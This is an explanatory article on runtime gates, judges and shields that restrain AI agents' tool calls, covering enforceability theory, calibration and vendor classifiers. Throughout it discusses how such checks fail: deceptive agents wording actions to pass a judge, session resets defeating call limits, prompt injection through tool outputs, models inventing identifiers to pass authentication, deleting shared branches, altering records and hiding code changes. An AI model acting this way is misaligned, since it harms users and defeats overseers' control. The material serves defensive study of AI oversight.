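# Limits of runtime policy enforcement against strategically deceptive AI agents

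## How runtime checks on AI agents work

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to a program outside the model, such as a request to run a command, send an email or transfer money. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next call. Because emails can't be unsent and payments are hard to recall, many developers add a component between the model and the program that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. Researchers and vendors variously call this component a guardrail, policy engine, shield or gate.

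The design goes back at least to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which described the reference monitor, a part of an operating system that checks every attempt by a program to read or write data. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and its builders must be able to analyse and test it completely. A gate for an AI agent sits in the same position, but its job is harder because the agent chooses its steps as it goes and some of the rules concern what a message means as well as where it is sent.

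*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reviews other ways developers can restrain an agent. Instructions in the prompt make a forbidden action less likely but don't block it if the agent proposes it. Ordinary access control does block actions, but only by type, so an agent allowed to read a database and send email can leak the data by reading it and then emailing it. An agent that can write code could bypass checks inside its own code. Reviewing logs afterwards detects violations but doesn't prevent them. The remaining option is a check outside the agent that runs before an action takes effect and takes account of what the agent has already done.

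### From proposal to decision

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gate of this kind. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine accepts or rejects it, and the model has no part in enforcement. The engine receives the tool's name, the call's arguments, the identity behind the request and, for some rules, a record of earlier calls.

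A runtime check can allow or block an agent's call, and products add other options. *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, the documentation for a toolkit from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes checks that can also ask a person to decide, defer the call until later, or replace its arguments, for instance to redirect a file write into an isolated folder. If several rules disagree, a denial overrides the rest. A check can also end the whole task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company runs on its own model evaluations. When a model tries to break out of a test environment, the classifier blocks the call, ends the task, and alerts a person.

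A runtime check can send doubtful calls to a person for approval, but that person may not review them carefully. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the rejection rate at 3% and found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, so those sessions have no human check. High acceptance doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may have been fine. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one step that a gate can use, whose value depends on when the gate requests approval and what it shows the reviewer.

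*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can by default read files and run local commands, but can edit files only in specified folders and has no network access. The other 720 needed to cross the sandbox's boundary and went to a second model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. The second model therefore reviewed about 7% of the agent's actions, and the design relies on the sandbox to restrict the rest.

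A denial also gives the agent information. Codex returns the reviewer's reason with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround, and it interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Claude Code brings in a person after three consecutive denials or twenty in total. These limits matter because a denied agent will propose another action, which may be better or worse than the one the check blocked.

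### An assistant that sends email and moves money

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of gates for tool-using agents, uses a small example that illustrates the remaining terms. An assistant acts for a user through two tools. One sends an email with a given body to a given recipient, and the other transfers a given amount to a given recipient. Three policies apply.

| Policy | What the gate must know | How it can decide |
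|---|---|---|
| Personal-data rule: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list | The recipient, the list, and whether the body contains personal data | Exactly for the list; by judgement for the personal data |
| Daily cap: never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a fixed sum | The recipient, the amount, the total so far, and the date from a trusted clock | Exactly |
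| Revocation rule: send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Exactly |

An agent's trace is the sequence of actions it has taken so far. In Ray's model, a blocked proposal does not enter the trace because it has no outside effect. A policy is a rule that divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It has to cover traces, not just single actions, because the same action can be harmless or forbidden depending on what came before. For example, if total transfers are capped at $5,000, a $2,000 transfer to a supplier is acceptable as the first transfer but violates the policy after two others of the same size.

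To enforce the cap, the gate keeps one running total for each recipient and day. When the agent proposes to send an amount *v*, the gate tests whether

total so far + *v* ≤ cap

and blocks the transfer if the answer is no. This is an exact predicate: a test that a machine can decide without error from the data it holds. The revocation rule needs even less, a single stored fact that changes once. Some exact predicates need no trace at all. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is under $500, and the gate can read both from the call and its credentials.

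An exact test can still fail to enforce the intended limit if it counts the wrong events or if its count can be reset. InfoQ recounts a case from AWS in which an agent issues three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when they arrive. A rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that limits on the number of calls apply only within one session, and that a caller who supplies the session's identifier can reset the count by starting a new session. Running totals have the same scope. AWS therefore does not offer the call limit as a security control against a determined caller.

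Checking whether the recipient is on a list is exact, but no list or formula settles whether a paragraph contains personal data. Pattern matching can find most strings shaped like phone numbers, but it cannot determine whether a name belongs to a public figure or a private customer, or whether a vague description identifies somebody. That part of the personal-data rule needs a judge, which is a fallible classifier, usually a language model, that estimates whether an action breaks a rule about meaning or intent.

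A judge's miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of violating actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 emails to recipients who are not on the list, and 50 of them contain personal data. A judge that stops 49 of those 50, along with 19 of the 950 harmless ones, has a miss rate and a false-block rate of 2% each. Even at these low rates, more than a quarter of the emails it stops are harmless, because harmless emails are so much more common.

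Most judges produce a score and flag everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks, until the gate misses nothing because it blocks everything. A cruder but useful option for the personal-data rule, short of blocking everything, is to drop the judge and block every email to an unapproved recipient. This makes the rule exact, but it also blocks all the harmless emails to those recipients.

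OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter, a small model that marks personal data in text, on a public benchmark. The model missed about 2% of the personal data (a recall of about 98%). Its precision, the share of marked text that really was personal, was between 94% and 97%, depending on whether OpenAI corrected errors it had found in the benchmark's labels. Precision varies with how common personal data is in the sample, so it doesn't measure how often a check would block harmless text. OpenAI also warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, both of which are common in real correspondence.

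Deployed rules often mix the two kinds of test. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only if the 24-hour total stays under 60,000, a classifier finds no account number in the message, and the caller does not belong to a blocked group. AWS describes its enforcement as deterministic, and the engine does apply this rule the same way every time, but the classifier can still be wrong. If it misses an account number, the engine will permit the transfer whenever the other two conditions are met.

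### Four sources of dangerous action

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might propose something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes a step the user would not have approved. Anthropic's log of internal incidents has several examples, including an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, where somebody plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output to make the agent serve the attacker's purpose. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

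Any of the four could lead the email-and-payments assistant to make the same call. It might send a customer's full file to an outside contractor because that would speed up a refund, because it mistook the contractor for a colleague, because an incoming invoice contained hidden instructions, or because the disclosure served some end that the user knows nothing about. Anthropic's answer in every case is to block the action. One attraction of gates is that a transfer can be checked against the cap without establishing why the agent proposed it.

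The source of a violation matters more when the check is a judge. A judge's miss rate is measured on a particular set of examples, and Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because its internal testing had produced examples of those. Its engineers said they did not see misaligned models in practice at the time. Anthropic has since published case studies of models that pursued their own motivation against a user's instructions, including by altering records and hiding a code change, which are a start on a set of deliberate violations. A miss rate measured on accidents may still be a poor guide to deliberate violations, because an agent that violates a policy by accident has not tried to get the violation past the judge.

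### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Vendors and researchers both speak of gates that guarantee something, and they can mean quite different things by it. Ray's theory separates three.

The strongest guarantee is soundness. Ray calls a gate sound if the resulting trace never violates the policy, whatever the agent proposes and in whatever order. This guarantee is not probabilistic and assumes nothing about the agent's aims. A gate that blocks everything would be sound, so Ray also requires that the gate not interfere with an agent whose proposals all comply. A gate can meet both requirements for the daily cap and the revocation rule, and Ray proves for which other policies this is possible. The proof assumes that the predicates are correct and covers only the actions that the gate decides on.

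The guarantee that a judge can have is weaker and holds on average over a known population of cases. The developer collects examples of violations, runs the judge on them, and sets the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a target. If a task has *H* actions and the developer will accept a probability δ that the task includes a violation, a miss rate of at most δ/*H* per action is enough. For a task of 20 actions and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 0.25% per action. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the violations in deployment must be statistically interchangeable with those in the collection. Even then, it is an average over many deployments and many possible collections, so an unlucky collection can leave a particular gate with a miss rate above its target.

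A guaranteed miss rate can also be of no practical use. When Ray calibrated 23 judges to a miss rate of 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything. This is little evidence about the judges themselves, because Ray had 35 violating examples and used about half of them at a time, which is too few to support a 5% claim for any judge, however good. Developers who want this kind of guarantee for rare and serious violations need enough examples of those violations to calibrate on.

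The third kind of guarantee holds on average against an adversary of bounded power. Ray's adversary knows how the judge scores actions and where the threshold lies, and can alter the text that the judge reads, but only up to a fixed amount, such as a certain number of inserted words. The action itself stays the same. Let η be the most that such tampering can add to the miss rate at any threshold. The probability of a violation during the task is then at most

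δ + *H* × η

or 1, if the sum is larger. With the same 20 actions and 5% tolerance, an η of two percentage points raises the bound to 45%, and at five points the bound is 1 and promises nothing. Ray found that a short addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 points for 8 of 11 judges. That was at one fixed threshold, so it does not settle what would happen at a carefully calibrated one. If η were 20 points there as well, the guarantee would be gone within five actions.

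The bound on this adversary applies only to tampering with the judge's view of an action that somebody else has chosen. An agent that works against its overseers chooses the action itself. It may be strategically deceptive, meaning that it chooses actions to keep its overseers believing something false, in pursuit of a goal they would reject. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against such a model, which could word a request so that it looks benign or do its work inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. They also do not expect systems of this type to provide deterministic guarantees. Exact rules do provide them, but for a narrower set of policies, and those guarantees depend on records and boundaries that the agent may be able to influence. Which of the three guarantees still holds when the agent is strategically deceptive, and for which policies?

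## Rules a runtime check can enforce without error

Soundness is the only one of the three guarantees that requires no assumption about the agent's aims. Computer scientists studying ordinary, often untrusted programs worked out which policies a check can soundly enforce long before AI agents existed. Their main result limits every check that must decide at the moment of action, because such a check has so little information.

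### Why only safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way. Schneider first defined a policy very broadly, as any test on the whole set of traces a program can produce, and then narrowed the definition in three steps.

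A monitor sees one run of the program. It has no access to the runs that the program would have produced with other inputs, so it can only enforce a policy that judges each trace by itself. If *P* is the test for a single trace, then

the program complies if and only if *P* accepts every trace it can produce.

This already excludes rules about what an outsider could infer about a secret from a program's output, because whether a program breaks such a rule depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different.

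A monitor also cannot see the future. Suppose a trace is unacceptable now but would become acceptable if the program took one more step. The program might halt before taking it, so the monitor has to reject the trace immediately. An enforceable policy therefore has no violations that later steps can repair:

if *P* rejects a finite trace, *P* also rejects every continuation of it.

Finally, a monitor that rejects a trace has to do so after finitely many steps:

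if *P* rejects a trace, *P* already rejects some finite beginning of it.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Every violation is visible at a definite step, and nothing after that step can repair it. The daily cap is a safety property because the violation occurs at the transfer that takes the total over the cap, and no later transfer lowers the total. The revocation rule is also a safety property. "Answer every customer eventually" is not, because the assistant could still answer no matter how long it has waited.

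The result means that a monitor can forbid actions but can't compel them. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it. Similarly, an agent can comply with every rule its gate enforces and still leave the user's task undone.

### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata, simple machines that change state as the program acts. One of them enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. In that state the monitor allows every step, and a file read moves the automaton permanently to "file read". That state has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message but allows every other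 step.

Access control by type of action lets an agent read a database and then email the contents. An automaton that stores a single bit can stop this leak, but it also stops harmless messages. The developer wants to block only messages that carry information from the database, and no monitor can enforce exactly that rule. The automaton instead enforces a stricter rule, which guarantees that no such message is sent.

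A developer can always make a rule stricter in this way, because ruling out more traces never breaks a safety property. When several monitors check the same program, they together enforce all of their policies. A developer can therefore write the daily cap and the revocation rule as two small automata and let an action through only if both accept it.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only accept a step or halt the program. The paper studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress and insert actions. An edit automaton can act as if it had carried out actions while holding them in a buffer, then release the whole sequence once it is acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction.

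An edit automaton can also enforce some policies that a trace can violate for a while and then satisfy again. Ligatti and colleagues call these renewal properties, meaning that an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. One example is the rule that every payment must later have a confirmation. A trace violates this rule after an unconfirmed payment but satisfies it again once a confirmation arrives, so the rule is not a safety property. The automaton can still enforce it by holding each payment until a confirmation arrives and then releasing both.

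Even this monitor cannot enforce some policies, such as a rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. The program could always open a new file before closing the last open one, so that at least one file is always open. Ligatti and colleagues show that this rule is not a renewal property. A monitor that held back the program's actions until every file was closed would wait forever, even though the program was complying.

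The buffer also works only if nothing outside the monitor has to react to the action. For example, a monitor can't hold an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Actions whose effect depends on when they happen cause a similar problem.

Ray uses the payment rule to prove that this reduces what a gate for AI agents can enforce. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was going to comply. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the rule has been violated and the gate can't recall the money. Replacing the payment with a different action doesn't help either, because that would alter a compliant trace. Ray also shows that a gate gains nothing here by deciding at random.

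A gate regains some of the edit automaton's power over tool calls that the software can undo by itself. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, separates these calls from the ones the software can't undo by itself. File writes held in memory and database transactions are undoable, and go through a buffer that commits them or rolls them back. The design classes emails, public posts, blockchain transactions and deletions from somebody else's storage as calls the software can't undo by itself.

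A developer can also sometimes make a rule enforceable by changing the order of events. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a runtime check can enforce it by storing one fact per payment. This works if the user confirms the payment, but not if the confirmation is the recipient's receipt, which comes after the payment.

### Actions a gate can see but not stop

A rule must be a safety property for a monitor to enforce it, but some safety properties still can't be enforced. Schneider noticed that a monitor can't stop anyone from waiting for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds, although this rule is a safety property, because the monitor can't stop time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) developed this into a general theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions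 it can only observe.

A monitor can enforce some safety properties, in Schneider's sense, but not others. It can enforce a rule that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can observe both and refuse logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units after every request, because that rule is violated when time runs out without a delivery, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

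Basin and colleagues give three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a monitor to enforce a rule without error. Every violation must become irreparable at an action the monitor can stop. An algorithm must be able to decide whether any finite trace is the beginning of an acceptable one. The empty trace, in which nothing has happened yet, must also be acceptable.

For the email-and-payments assistant, the gate can observe the user revoking access but should not be able to prevent it. The gate can still enforce the revocation rule, because the violation is a later send, which it can block. If a rule instead forbade pending transfers at the moment of revocation, the revocation itself would complete the violation. The gate could prevent that only by never letting a transfer become pending, which would block many acceptable transfers.

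### The theorem for tool-using agents

Much of this theory treats actions as symbols from a fixed list. An agent's calls carry data without any fixed limit, since the assistant can pay any recipient any amount. Ray's theorem of July 2026 covers such calls. It takes as given a set of exact predicates that the gate can query, and holds for any policy that at least one trace satisfies:

A gate can enforce the policy soundly and without interfering with compliant agents if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise from its memory which finite traces are still acceptable.

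This memory consists of a finite set of states, a few stored values (such as the name of the user who logged in) and counters, which can include one for each recipient.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the state of the trace and, for each proposal, computes the state that would follow. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps its current state. Otherwise it allows the proposal and moves to the new state. The trace starts out acceptable and every allowed step keeps it acceptable, so it never becomes unacceptable. A compliant agent never proposes a step into a bad state, so the gate never interferes with it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) argues step by step in the same way that, in a system that controls the order of tool calls, a trace that complied before a call also complies after it. If that system can't obtain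 a compliant call within a set number of attempts, it returns an error.

The other half shows that no gate can do more. If a policy is not a safety property, some endless trace violates it even though every finite beginning of that trace could still have led to an acceptable one. At each step the agent might be about to complete an acceptable trace, so a gate that doesn't interfere with compliant agents has to allow the step. It therefore allows every step of the violating trace. The gate's memory must also be sufficient to recognise acceptable beginnings, because its decisions to allow or block steps identify them.

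### A counter for each recipient

The daily cap shows how the recipe works with data. The state is a table of running totals for each recipient and day, where a missing entry counts as zero. The gate updates an entry only if it allows the transfer.

Suppose the cap is $5,000 and the assistant has already paid a supplier $4,000 today. If it proposes another $2,000, the gate blocks the transfer because the total would be $6,000. The entry stays at $4,000, so a proposal for $1,000 succeeds and brings the total to the cap. Each supplier has a separate entry for each day, so the gate never has to reset or reduce a counter. The time to find an entry grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so the method remains fast with a very large number of recipients.

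### Which rules a machine can analyse

A gate can apply a rule correctly even if the rule contains a mistake. For example, two of the rule's conditions might contradict each other, so that it never blocks anything. Whether a program can find such mistakes before deployment depends on the language the rules are written in.

Ray's answer depends on whether counters can go down. Two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero are enough to simulate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action only if the simulated program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every rule in this language whether the rule will ever block anything. The gate can still enforce each rule, because it only has to follow the rule one step at a time.

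The question becomes decidable if counters only go up and the rule compares them only with fixed numbers, not with each other. Once a counter passes the largest number in the rule, its exact value no longer matters, which leaves finitely many cases. Recipients don't affect each other's totals, so a program analysing the cap needs to examine only one recipient. This restricted language can express the daily cap, the revocation rule, quotas per period and the requirement to log in before access.

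Basin and colleagues showed that an algorithm can decide whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is written as a finite automaton, but not if it is written as a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack of unlimited depth. Expressing the rule that a system must undo its steps in reverse order after a failure requires such a stack. A monitor that could stop every action, including the failure, could enforce this rule, but no algorithm can decide enforceability for all such rules.

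| Language of the rules | Question | Can a machine always answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Is the policy enforceable? | Yes, though it may take very long |
| Temporal logic with time limits | Is the policy enforceable? | Yes, at a still higher worst-case cost |
| Pushdown automata | Is the policy enforceable? | No |
| Counters that only rise, compared with fixed numbers | Can the rule ever block anything? | Yes, though it may take very long |
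| Two counters that rise, fall and test for zero | Can the rule ever block anything? | No |

### Why the agent's intentions don't matter

Soundness holds for every stream of proposals, even when the agent plans ahead and bases each proposal on everything that has taken effect so far. Each allowed step keeps the trace acceptable, so the proof doesn't depend on where a proposal came from or why the agent made it.

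Exact rules are valuable against strategic deception because a false explanation for a transfer doesn't change the recipient, the amount, the total or the date, and the gate's decision depends only on these. An agent that has read the gate's code and knows the current total can use that knowledge only to transfer exactly the remaining allowance, which the policy permits. A judge offers no comparable assurance, because a deceptive agent can choose which violations the judge has to evaluate.

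The guarantee covers only the rules in the policy. Under the daily cap, the assistant can still pay the wrong supplier or divide a large sum among several recipients. If a judge supplies one of the predicates, the theorem holds for a different policy from the one the developer intended. For the personal-data rule, the gate would guarantee only that no email *flagged by the judge* goes to an unapproved recipient.

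The theorem also depends on several conditions, some of which an agent could try to undermine:

- The predicates give correct answers. The facts behind them therefore have to come from sources that the agent can't falsify. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, uses only the results of real tool calls and what the user has said, and ignores the model's own claims. This precaution matters even without deception: *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which models invented user identifiers and so got past authentication checks.
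- The gate's record of past actions is complete and the agent can't reset it. The call limits that AWS applies only within a session fail this condition if the caller can start a new session.
- The date comes from a trusted clock. Each new day brings a new allowance, so an agent that could change the date could spend the allowance repeatedly.
- The gate handles proposals one at a time. AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers shows what can go wrong otherwise. Changes to the rules need similar care. The system in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) places every overlapping call either wholly before or wholly after a change, so that no call runs under a mixture of old and new rules.
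- The agent can't alter the gate. Schneider requires that the program have no means of writing to the monitor's variables or rules.
- Every action with an effect passes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation.
- Blocking an action can never itself violate a policy.

The last condition is reasonable for payments and emails, where the usual danger is that the agent does something it shouldn't. It fails where the situation can get worse while the agent does nothing.

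### Shields: blocking before it is too late

A gate that blocks only a car's final move over a cliff acts too late, because the car had to start braking long before the edge and no available action can save it now. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes gates for such cases in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, and some trials can be dangerous. These gates, called shields, look ahead using a model of how the environment may respond.

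To build a shield, the developer supplies a safety property and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment makes any move the model permits and the agent's side responds with an action. It finds every state from which the agent's side can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of these states, so it intervenes at the last point where a violation can still be prevented.

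One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank before the controller was allowed to close the valve. A check on the current level alone would allow the valve to open, because 94 litres is still within the limits.

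A shield can offer the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both designs, it blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under its model of the environment, and the guarantee holds whatever the agent has learned. But if the shield always replaces unsafe choices, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training.

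The same reasoning could apply to the payments assistant. Suppose the company's account holds $50,000 and must still hold $30,000 on Friday to pay wages. Other systems also draw on the account, and the gate can't stop them. If the developer assumes that they will take at most $8,000 before Friday, the gate can let the assistant spend

50,000 − 30,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 dollars.

If the other systems actually take $15,000 after the assistant has spent its $12,000, only $23,000 remains for wages. This violates the rule even though every decision the gate made was correct under its model. Enforcing the daily cap requires no such model, because the gate's own count contains all the relevant information.

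The original shield, from Alshiekh and colleagues, stops blocking actions once events contradict its model of the environment. They guarantee correct behaviour only in environments that fit the model, so their algorithm counts any contradiction as a win for the agent's side. Every state after that counts as a winning one, and the shield allows every action. A developer could add an alarm or a safe fallback for this case, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

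Many later shields work with probabilities, which the developer often has to estimate from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of shield built from such data in small simulated environments, including versions of Pacman. Shields that treated the best estimates as exact often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate, even though their agents earned high rewards. Robust shields, which assumed the worst probabilities compatible with the data at a 95% confidence level, met the required level. However, their agents earned less while data was scarce, and with very few samples it was sometimes impossible to build a robust shield. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, with three repetitions, so the paper's proof is stronger evidence for the method than its experimental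 results are.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its model while the agent acts. In most of the environments tested, it allowed about as many violations as a shield with the true model. This result is encouraging, but it is an average over simulations. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), provable safety with a learned model requires a formal guarantee that the model is accurate.

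Data alone can't provide such a guarantee, because no number of good outcomes proves that a bad one is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the developer knows which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability. Both assumptions seem hard to justify for an agent with a command line and a network connection. According to the survey, current runtime monitors for language-model agents guarantee safety over only one step or a few, while methods that check longer sequences against a model have too many possible states to check in tasks of realistic size.

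## Checks that rely on judgement, and how well they catch accidents

Exact rules can't determine whether a paragraph identifies a customer or whether the user agreed to a deletion, so a gate needs a judge for such questions. Developers and outside researchers have measured how often judges miss accidents, with very different results.

### Why consent needs a judge

In Anthropic's case of the deleted branches, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the agent issued a command to delete those on the shared server. Another user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Both commands were ordinary, and the problem was whether the user's request covered them.

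Ray tested whether judges can recognise consent when the action itself gives no clue. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, and presented each in two versions with the same call and text. The instruction came from the user, who has authority to give it, in one version and from a tool's output, which has no authority, in the other. A judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Given the context, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with half a billion gave equal scores every time. To recognise consent, a judge therefore needs the right context and enough ability to use it.

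### The price of fewer misses

A theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 gives the best possible exchange between a judge's misses and its false blocks. For each piece of evidence that a judge might receive, calculate the ratio

how often the evidence accompanies a violation ÷ how often it accompanies an acceptable action.

The best rule blocks the cases with the highest ratio first and continues down the list until the miss rate is low enough. Any other rule with the same miss rate must leave out some case with a high ratio and make up for it with cases that have lower ones. It then blocks at least as many acceptable actions to catch the same share of violations. (If the target falls in the middle of a group of equal cases, the best rule blocks some of that group at random.)

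The resulting curve, the Neyman–Pearson frontier, gives the lowest achievable false-block rate for each miss rate. Ray points out that no combination of judges gets below the curve if they all use the same information. Better information can lower the curve, because the best rule can ignore what it doesn't need. A real model may still do worse with more context, since it may not use the context well.

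The scores from Ray's simulated judge follow a bell curve centred on 0 for acceptable actions and one centred on 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is good, giving a random violation a higher score than a random acceptable action about 96% of the time. But to miss only 5% of violations, it has to block about 20% of acceptable actions.

### From one action to a whole task

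A small miss rate per action can add up over a task. Suppose an agent proposes *H* violating actions and the judge misses each with probability *b*, independently of the others. The judge stops all of them with probability (1 − *b*)^*H*, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*H*.

With *b* = 0.05 and *H* = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The table shows the formula's results for the simulated judge at four thresholds.

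| Miss rate per action | Lowest possible false-block rate | Chance that at least one of 20 violations passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 88% |
| 5% | 20% | 64% |
| 1% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.25% | 62% | 5% |

To bring the risk for the whole task down to 5%, this judge would have to block well over half of the agent's acceptable actions.

The formula describes an agent whose every action is a violation. An agent that only commits violations by accident is much easier to guard against. If each action independently has a probability *q* of being a violation, the chance that at least one violation passes becomes 1 − (1 − *qb*)^*H*. With one violation per hundred actions and the same 5% miss rate, that chance is only about 1% for a 20-action task.

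The assumption that the judge's misses are independent is the weaker one. A judge that misses one kind of dangerous command will probably miss it again. If the 20 violations are all alike, the judge may catch all of them or none, and the chance that at least one passes could be as low as 5%. If the judge never misses more than one violation in the same task, the chance could reach 100%. Measuring the miss rate on single actions can't show where in this range a real task falls.

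### Setting the threshold from examples

A developer doesn't know the two bell curves, and so has to set the threshold from recorded violations. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee that requires no knowledge of how the scores behave. Suppose the developer has *n* violations and will accept a miss rate of *t*. The judge scores each violation, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

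*k* = (*n* + 1) × *t*, rounded down.

The gate then blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. A new violation passes only if it scores below the fifth-lowest score in the collection. If the new violation is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it passes in only five of them. The miss rate is therefore at most 5% even if the judge is poor, although a poor judge causes more false blocks.

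When *k* rounds down to zero, there is no score to use as a threshold, and the gate has to block everything. A 5% target requires at least 19 recorded violations. Keeping the overall risk of a 20-action task to 5% requires a target of 0.25% per action, and therefore at least 399 recorded violations. Ray's 23 judges had only 17 or 18 recorded violations at a time, so they all blocked everything at 5%.

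At a 10% target, *k* was 1, so the threshold was the lowest score that any recorded violation had received. A single violation that looked harmless could therefore lower the threshold a lot. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed about 1% of violations at this target but blocked 78% of the acceptable items. That is a poor trade-off, but the items were short task descriptions without any history or tool output, so the result is weak evidence about how a judge with both would perform. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, another judge blocked only 3% of the acceptable ones at the same target.

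Ray also tested gates on a small agent, using 949 tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 18% of tasks instead of 25%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance.

Exchangeability is plausible for accidents over a short period, while the model, its tools and the users' work stay much the same. Accidents may differ with a new model, or with the same model at a new company. A developer can also calibrate on whole tasks, which avoids dividing the tolerance by the number of actions but requires whole tasks to resemble the earlier ones. The assumption fails if an agent chooses its violations to evade the judge.

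### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Auto mode in Claude Code uses a classifier to judge actions, replacing most approval requests. It is widely used, and its published results are unusually detailed. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three groups. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so those actions run immediately. Edits to files in the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

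The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the outputs of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It removes the tool outputs because hostile instructions usually enter through them. A separate filter scans those outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

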